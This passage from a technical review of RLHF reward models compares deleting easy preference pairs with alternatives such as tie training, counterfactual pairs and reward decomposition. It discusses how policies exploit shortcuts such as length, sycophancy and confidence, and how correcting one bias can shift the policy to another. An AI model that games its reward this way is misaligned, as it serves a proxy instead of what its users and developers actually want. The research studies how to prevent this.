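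Vysogorets and colleagues therefore set a quota of images to keep from each class, in proportion to the class's error rate on held-out images, and delete the rest at random. With half of CIFAR-100 kept, this raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points.

Losing some prompts at random seems to matter much less. The study of repeated rounds compared two ways of drawing a fixed number of pairs from all the rounds so far. One allowed prompts to repeat, so it could miss some, and the other used every prompt exactly once. Using every prompt gave a slightly higher gold reward at KL divergences between 100 and 250. If each of the four rounds contributed a random quarter of its pairs, the first method would include about 68% of the prompts, with no topic missing more often than another. A loss cut-off does not delete pairs at random, so this result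 may not apply to it.

### Safety refusals

A loss cut-off may be most likely to delete pairs about refusing harmful requests. The reward model from *Patterning in Practice* ranked nearly all RM-Bench pairs about harmful requests correctly but was much less accurate on code, maths and general knowledge. If its margins are also larger on refusal pairs, those pairs would be among the first deleted.

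Safety pairs may also be scarce. In the RRM paper's data, the one source devoted to safety supplied 26,874 pairs, about 3.4% of those listed. If a developer deleted the easiest half of such a dataset, and that half contained 90% of the safety pairs, about 2,700 safety pairs would remain, or 0.7% of the new dataset.

The balance among the remaining safety pairs could change too. The same reward model was less accurate on harmless requests that sound alarming, where refusing is the wrong answer. More of those pairs would survive, so the remaining data would lean against refusing. The policy might still refuse harmful requests, since its starting model usually does and the KL penalty discourages change. But if the reward model no longer penalises harmful answers, the reward would not help preserve those refusals when training pushes against them. RM-Bench measures accuracy, not training loss,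 so developers should check the losses of their own safety pairs before deleting any.

Adding off-topic answers can also create safety problems. Liu and colleagues warn that their method can label an unsafe rejected answer as chosen when it is paired with an answer to another prompt, and can label a safe and an unsafe answer as a tie. They suggest filtering out such pairs with a safety model. Safety accuracy rose by 5 points with their larger reward model but did not change with a smaller one, Gemma 2 2B.

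### Wrong labels and minority preferences

Mislabelled pairs usually have a high loss, so they survive when easy pairs do not. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a developer deletes 500 pairs, all correctly labelled. The remaining 500 still include the 200 wrong labels, so the error rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. In general, if a fraction ε of the labels are wrong and a fraction f of the dataset goes, all of it correctly labelled, the new error rate is

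ε / (1 − f)

Real scoring models are less precise than this. If 5% of the deleted pairs also had wrong labels, 35% of the remaining pairs would have them.

The damage to the reward is larger than these percentages suggest. In a group of pairs with the same feature differences, where one answer is clearly better, 20% wrong labels give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the better answer and a fitted margin of ln 4, or 1.39. With 40% wrong, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1 and the margin falls by about 70%, to 0.41. Above 50%, the reward model would score the worse answer higher.

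Dataset builders often worry about the hardest pairs. The curators of the data used in RRM had already deleted pairs whose answers had similar scores, because those pairs were more likely to have wrong labels. A developer who also deletes the easiest pairs is left with only pairs of medium difficulty.

A defender of the proposal could reply that many high-loss labels are not mistakes. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that the standard model assumes all annotators share the same preferences, whereas real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. If 80% of annotators like detailed answers and 20% like short ones, the minority's labels will have a high loss even though nobody made an error. On this view, deleting easy pairs gives the minority's preferences more weight in training.

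Deleting easy pairs gives minority preferences more influence, and how much more depends on the deletion rate. Suppose annotators choose the detailed answer 800 times and the short one 200 times. Deleting 500 of the majority's choices doubles the minority's share to 40%. Deleting 700 leaves 100 against 200, so the reward model now favours short answers even though four in five annotators preferred detailed ones. Careless labels gain influence at the same rate as sincere minority views. The reward model also still gives each answer a single score, so it satisfies neither group when their preferences conflict.

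Separating these cases requires knowing who labelled each pair. One common model gives annotator j a reliability β_j, so the probability of choosing the preferred answer is σ(β_j m). An annotator with β_j near zero chooses almost at random. But β_j multiplies the whole reward, so it cannot represent someone who values accuracy as much as everyone else but prefers brevity. Representing that preference requires a separate weight on length for each person or group, as in the personalised reward models that Liu and colleagues describe. Developers still have to decide whether the policy should serve the average annotator, a particular group or each user separately, which they cannot determine from the loss on a pair.

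### Safer ways to delete pairs

Quotas can protect topics and kinds of comparison. *ToolRM* (2025), a reward model for AI agents that use software tools, balances its training pairs across data sources and across weak and strong preferences, so it deliberately keeps some easy pairs. The DRoP rule could set topic quotas for preference data if there were a set of trusted pairs for measuring errors. However, it would need an exception for refusals, because it deletes most heavily where accuracy is highest. A mistake on a harmful request may do far more harm than a formatting mistake, so the quota should reflect that harm as well as the error rate.

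Light deletion seems to do little harm. When Qi and colleagues deleted the easiest half of SHP, reward-model accuracy barely changed. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested the reverse rule, dropping the pairs whose answers had the most similar scores. Two versions of the rule gave almost the same results when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, but performance on two tests of instruction-following fell sharply when they discarded 90%. Heavy deletion from either end of the range can evidently reduce performance. Light deletion of easy pairs may not achieve much, though. In the earlier 1,000-pair calculation, removing half of them barely changed the balance between quality and length.

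A developer could also delete only redundant pairs, meaning those whose lesson many others repeat. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing new comparisons by the size of

√( Δφᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δφ )

which is large when existing pairs rarely differ in the same way. Used in reverse, a small value identifies a redundant pair. In the example with 10,000 pairs, each on-topic pair scores 5 and each length pair about 1. This rule would delete length pairs first and keep the on-topic ones, whereas a loss cut-off would probably do the opposite.

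Because the rule does not use labels, it would leave the length bias in place, as random deletion did in the 1,000-pair calculation. To weaken that bias by deletion, a developer has to remove a larger share of the pairs where the longer answer won than of the pairs where the shorter answer won. This requires selecting pairs by length and label instead of by loss.

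## Ways to weaken shortcuts without deleting easy pairs

A developer can keep every preference pair and instead change how much each one counts, add new pairs, or change the loss. Several of these methods are based on the same idea as the proposal, that a reward model learns shortcuts from some pairs and quality from others. But they use more direct signs of a shortcut than low loss, such as a reward margin that shrinks when only the formatting changes. If they can weaken shortcuts while the easy pairs stay in the data, then low loss was a poor way to choose which pairs to remove.

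### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces a pair's weight when the reward model's preference depends on surface features of the chosen answer. Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of each chosen answer. The rules strip out formatting, cut repetition and filler, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. They shorten an answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one, and edits to maths and code must keep every number.

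During training, the current reward model compares each edited version with the same rejected answer. If m is the original margin and m′ the margin after an edit, the pair's sensitivity is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits with m′ < 0)

where μ sets the penalty for edits that reverse the preference. The method then multiplies the pair's loss by

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

so every pair keeps some influence.

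The earlier pairs about basil and boiled eggs both had a margin of 3, so a loss cut-off could not separate them. If cutting the basil answer from four paragraphs to two sentences reduces that pair's margin to 0.2, its sensitivity is 2.8 and its weight falls to 0.1. The egg answer has nothing to cut, so that pair keeps its full weight.

However, the formula has the weakness that the weight depends on the size of the change even when the preference remains strong. A pair whose margin falls from 6 to 5 also gets the minimum weight.

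The team trained Qwen3 reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy comparisons changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Training took about 12% more computation. The team did not train a policy against either reward model.

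The results depended heavily on when the sensitivities were computed. When Liu and colleagues computed them once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and updating them more often improved accuracy steadily. Any method that fixes its list of bad pairs in advance, as the proposal does, could have the same problem. However, loss may be a more stable measure than sensitivity, since Gao, Li and colleagues found that models learned pairs in much the same order across runs.

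Performance was also best with a small positive minimum weight. Even the pairs most sensitive to style apparently contained something worth learning.

### Separating the part of the reward that ignores the prompt

A preference for long answers does not depend on the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, replaced the prompts in a strong reward model's training data with random ones. The model's reward margins stayed close to their original values, so they depended largely on the answers alone.

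Their method splits each margin into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part is the number d for which

average over prompts of σ(m(prompt) − d) = 1/2

where m(prompt) is the margin between the same two answers under a given prompt. The prompt-related part is the rest of the original margin. A binary search finds d without a second model. For datasets where the probability of generating each answer is unknown, the average gives the real prompt a fixed weight and divides the remainder equally among the others.

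Suppose d is the margin averaged over the real prompt and one other, with equal weights. If the longer basil answer scores 3 points higher under its own prompt and 2 points higher under a question about baking a potato, then d = 2.5, and only 0.5 points of the original margin depend on the prompt. For the egg answers, "six minutes" might score 3 points higher under its own prompt and 3 points lower under the potato question, where sixty minutes is about right. Then d = 0, and the whole margin depends on the prompt.

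At each step, the reward model trains only on pairs whose prompt-free part is below a moving threshold. The others return to the pool for possible later use, but each pair can return only a limited number of times, so some may never contribute to training. This is close to pruning, but it keeps pairs that are easy because the rejected answer gets the question wrong.

In one test, the team built a dataset in which the longer answer won 80% of the time. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free part rose quickly for pairs where the longer answer had won and fell for the others. Their method kept its values for the two groups much closer together, and average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

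Mao and colleagues also used their reward model to pick the best of 4 answers from a Llama 3 8B policy. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 38.5%, compared with 33.2% for an ordinary reward model. With 32 answers, the rates were 44.7% and 35.8%, so the advantage grew as selection put more pressure on the reward model. In a separate test with DPO, the raw win rate exceeded the length-controlled one by 8.3 points under the ordinary reward model and by 1.7 under theirs. The smaller gap suggests less reliance on length, although they did not track a gold reward during training. RRM, which adds off-topic answers, did almost as well with DPO.

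The split does not exactly separate shortcuts from quality. The method could miss sycophancy, which depends on the prompt because an answer can agree with users only if they have expressed a view. Gibberish is bad under almost any prompt, so a large prompt-free margin on a pair may reflect a real difference in quality.

### Selecting pairs by their measured effect

Influence functions refine the gradient-based measure that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used, by also taking the curvature of the loss into account. For training pair i and validation pair j, the influence is

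−(gradient of the loss on j)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on i)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With this sign convention, a positive value marks a harmful pair.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested influence-based pruning on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, leaving out the source texts to save computation. They trained a small Llama reward model, averaged each pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, deleted the most harmful pairs and trained again. Deleting 10% of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5% compared with training on all of them, but the gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

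The reverse experiment had a much larger effect. When the team deleted the 30% of pairs that a simpler measure, which ignores H, rated most helpful, accuracy dropped to chance. Deleting the wrong pairs can evidently hurt accuracy far more than deleting the right ones improves it, at least in a dataset this small. Influence also cannot identify a shortcut that the validation pairs share. If longer answers usually win there too, pairs that teach a length bias will look helpful.

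In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring effects on RM-Bench, which separates style from correctness. They made many slightly different versions of their trained reward model by adding noise to its weights while keeping the training loss low. For each training pair, they measured whether versions with a lower loss on that pair also tended to have a lower loss on the benchmark's easy, normal or hard comparisons. These covariances with the sign reversed, called the pair's susceptibilities, predict how the benchmark losses would change if the pair had more weight in training.

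The team then solved for the smallest changes in weight that should lower the loss on hard comparisons and raise it on easy ones. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight, so the team swapped their chosen and rejected answers. A new reward model trained with these weights scored 56.6% on hard comparisons, up from 42.4%, but 73.6% on easy ones, down from 87.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The model relied less on style but did not become better at recognising correct answers. The team used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to test the model. Accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

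The weights correlated only weakly with length (−0.23). Weights based on length alone overcorrected and hurt performance on RewardBench 2 more. Knowing that length is a shortcut is therefore not enough to identify which pairs the model learns it from.

The main side effect was a 44.1-point drop in accuracy on easy comparisons involving harmless requests that sound alarming. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. Restoring the weight of these pairs from an average of 0.27 to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points and left the gain on hard comparisons intact. Although length was a clue to the right answer in these pairs, the model also learned from them not to refuse harmless requests.

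The method also reduced the weight of pairs in which an instruction-trained model wrote the chosen answer and an untuned base model wrote the rejected one. These pairs are probably easy, but their susceptibilities indicated that they mostly improved RM-Bench accuracy, so deleting them would have discarded useful data. They lost weight because they helped easy comparisons more than hard ones.

All this took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The same weights raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points on a smaller model from the same family and 13.6 points on a larger one, but by only 2.8 points on a Llama model. The team did not train a policy.

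### Adding pairs that contradict a shortcut

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, kept the original pairs and added new ones. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features at a time, then compared four reward models' choices with human majority votes. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases.

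One study made training pairs from existing pairs in which neither answer had the shortcut feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected answer, and the chosen answer remained the winner. This can turn an easy pair into a hard one. For example, if a pair has a margin of 3 because of quality and the reward model gives jargon 4 points, adding jargon to the rejected answer changes the margin to −1 and raises the loss from 0.05 to 1.31. A developer who had deleted the easy pair could not have rewritten it.

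After further training on a mix of the new pairs and ordinary ones, disagreement with people fell to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Accuracy on RewardBench was essentially unchanged.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute those increases to overcorrection. The original reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and chose lists about as often. A developer therefore needs to know the direction and size of a bias before adding pairs against it. These experiments did not train a policy against the reward models, so we don't know whether one would have hacked them less.

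### Adding ties

Tie training, from *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, can weaken shortcuts that nobody has identified. A developer collects pairs of equally good answers and adds them to the ordinary preference pairs. The developer either picks the winner of each tie at random or includes the pair twice with opposite labels. The loss function stays the same.

The paper first proves that a shortcut feature correlated with true value can keep a nonzero weight in the reward even if every label is correct and the supply of pairs is unlimited. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that training changes only the weights, and that the weights stay fairly close to their starting values. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a follow-up, summarises the two causes of shortcut learning as an average difference in the shortcut between chosen and rejected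 answers, and a correlation between the shortcut and core features.

In an earlier calculation, by contrast, a model trained to convergence gave length a weight of exactly zero when annotators ignored it. The difference probably comes from the assumption that weights stay close to their starting values. A KL penalty or a short training run leaves the weights closer to their values after the first gradient step, when length still had a positive weight.

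With one more assumption, about the stability of training, the theorem about ties shows that adding ties reduces the weight on a shortcut if some tied answers differ in that shortcut. The reduction grows with the share of ties, and near-ties work almost as well as exact ones. Training only on ties would drive shortcut weights to zero, but the model would learn nothing about quality.

In the 1,000-pair example with annotators who leaned towards length, the fitted length weight was 1.27. At that weight, if two answers tie on quality and one is longer by 1, a label favouring the longer answer pulls the weight up with a loss slope of 0.22, while a label favouring the shorter one pulls it down with a slope of 0.78. Random labels help because, when they are balanced between the two answers, their net effect is to pull the length weight towards zero. They put no direct pull on the quality weight,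 because quality does not differ within the pair.

Adding 400 such ties to the 1,000 pairs and fitting the model again gives the last row below. The other rows repeat the earlier results for comparison:

| Training pairs | w_c (quality) | w_s (length) | w_s / w_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 | 1.67 | 1.27 | 0.76 |
| Half of the easy pairs deleted | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 400 ties added | 1.72 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

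Labelling equally good answers as ties halves the length weight and leaves the quality weight almost unchanged, while deleting easy pairs weakens both. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of ties because it assumes that someone can recognise equally good answers that the dataset's annotators could not.

The paper's main language-model experiment asked Llama 3.2 1B to choose between two hotels. Price, distance to a convention centre, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as street number, lobby size and number of employees had a correlation of 0.99 with true value in the training data. The team trained the model with DPO, then tested it with that correlation intact, removed and reversed. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

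| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% ties, similar in irrelevant details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% ties, very different in irrelevant details | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The ties were extra data, which might account for some of the gain. But of two equally large sets of ties, the one with larger differences in irrelevant details worked better when the correlation was reversed. In a separate test on a simpler neural network, increasing the ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy at about 25% under a reversed correlation. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% by 32,000 pairs.

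In the last row of the table, the model did slightly better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, so the ties may have overcorrected. The task was also artificial, and true value was known exactly. In ordinary preference data, a judge who overrates length would rate a long, mediocre answer as equal to a short, good one. Training on that "tie" would preserve some of the length bias.

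Ties are the opposite of easy pairs because, with balanced labels, the average loss on a tie cannot fall below 0.693, the loss at a margin of zero. The success of tie training is therefore better evidence for adding this kind of hard pair than for deleting easy ones. Collecting ties may be expensive, and *Selective Tie Learning* proposes choosing them from a fixed pool according to how much each should reduce reliance on shortcuts.

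Other methods change the objective instead of the data. RePO ignores pairs once they become easy. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* presents PRISM (unrelated to the feedback dataset of the same name), which trains the reward model to be less sensitive to shortcut features such as wordiness or tone. The paper reports better accuracy on unfamiliar data and policies that depend less on shortcuts.

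### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A policy that can no longer get reward through length may get it another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general risk of correcting reward models one bias at a time. A typical correction estimates how much the reward depends on a feature in a fixed set of answers, then subtracts that amount. The correction works by construction on those answers, but the policy goes on to write different ones, in which the features may be related differently.

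A two-feature example shows how the bias can move. Let length and expressed confidence each have a variance of 1 in the starting policy's answers, with a covariance of −0.5 because hedging takes extra words. If both features are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, optimising it with a KL penalty changes average confidence by

(w_confidence − 0.5 × w_length) / β

With β = 1, a length weight of 1 and a confidence weight of 0.5, the change in confidence is zero because the reward for confidence and the indirect effect of longer answers cancel. If the length weight is removed, confidence rises by 0.5, even though the reward model's weight on confidence has not changed. If the covariance had been +0.5, removing the length weight would have made the policy less confident than keeping it.

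Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. They construct four starting policies for which the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test data are identical. With one policy, the correction succeeds. With another, it succeeds but increases a different bias. With the third, it replaces one bias with another without improving true reward, and with the fourth, it overcorrects and lowers true reward. No score computed on the fixed test data can distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. Testing the policies' own answers can distinguish them if the tester also tracks the other biases.

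They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, subtracting up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. At the strongest penalty, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens on average. The policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. However, some of the accuracy loss may have come directly from writing less rather than from a new shortcut. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

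The team also retested two published corrections on five reward models. One of them cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across AlpacaEval answers. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the overall figure was misleading. The team also surveyed 30 published methods and found that no paper reported enough evidence to rule out that its correction had moved the bias elsewhere.

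Their formal definition covers corrections that target a named feature, which pruning by loss does not do, but the mechanism still applies. In the two-feature example, confidence rises because the length weight has fallen, whether a penalty or the deletion of easy pairs lowered it. Pruning may also reduce several weights at once, which makes the result harder to predict. And because a loss cut-off is not tied to a specific bias, the developer cannot tell from it which biases to check afterwards.

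Methods that leave the shortcut unnamed have the same problem, including tie training, though ties that differ in many ways should weaken several shortcuts together. The table compares the methods with deletion by loss:

| Method | Must the shortcut be known? | Is coverage kept? | Did anyone measure hacking by the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF | Yes, by type | Yes | No |
| Prompt-free split | No, but it must not depend on the prompt | Mostly | Indirectly, through win rates |
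| Influence-function pruning | No, but it needs unbiased validation pairs | Mostly, at 10% deletion | No |
| Susceptibilities | No, but a benchmark must expose it | Mostly, though some labels change | No |
| Counterfactual pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tie training | No, but tied answers must differ in it | Yes | Only reliance on planted shortcuts |
| PRISM | Yes, by type | Yes | Only reliance on shortcuts |
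| Deleting low-loss pairs | No | No | No |
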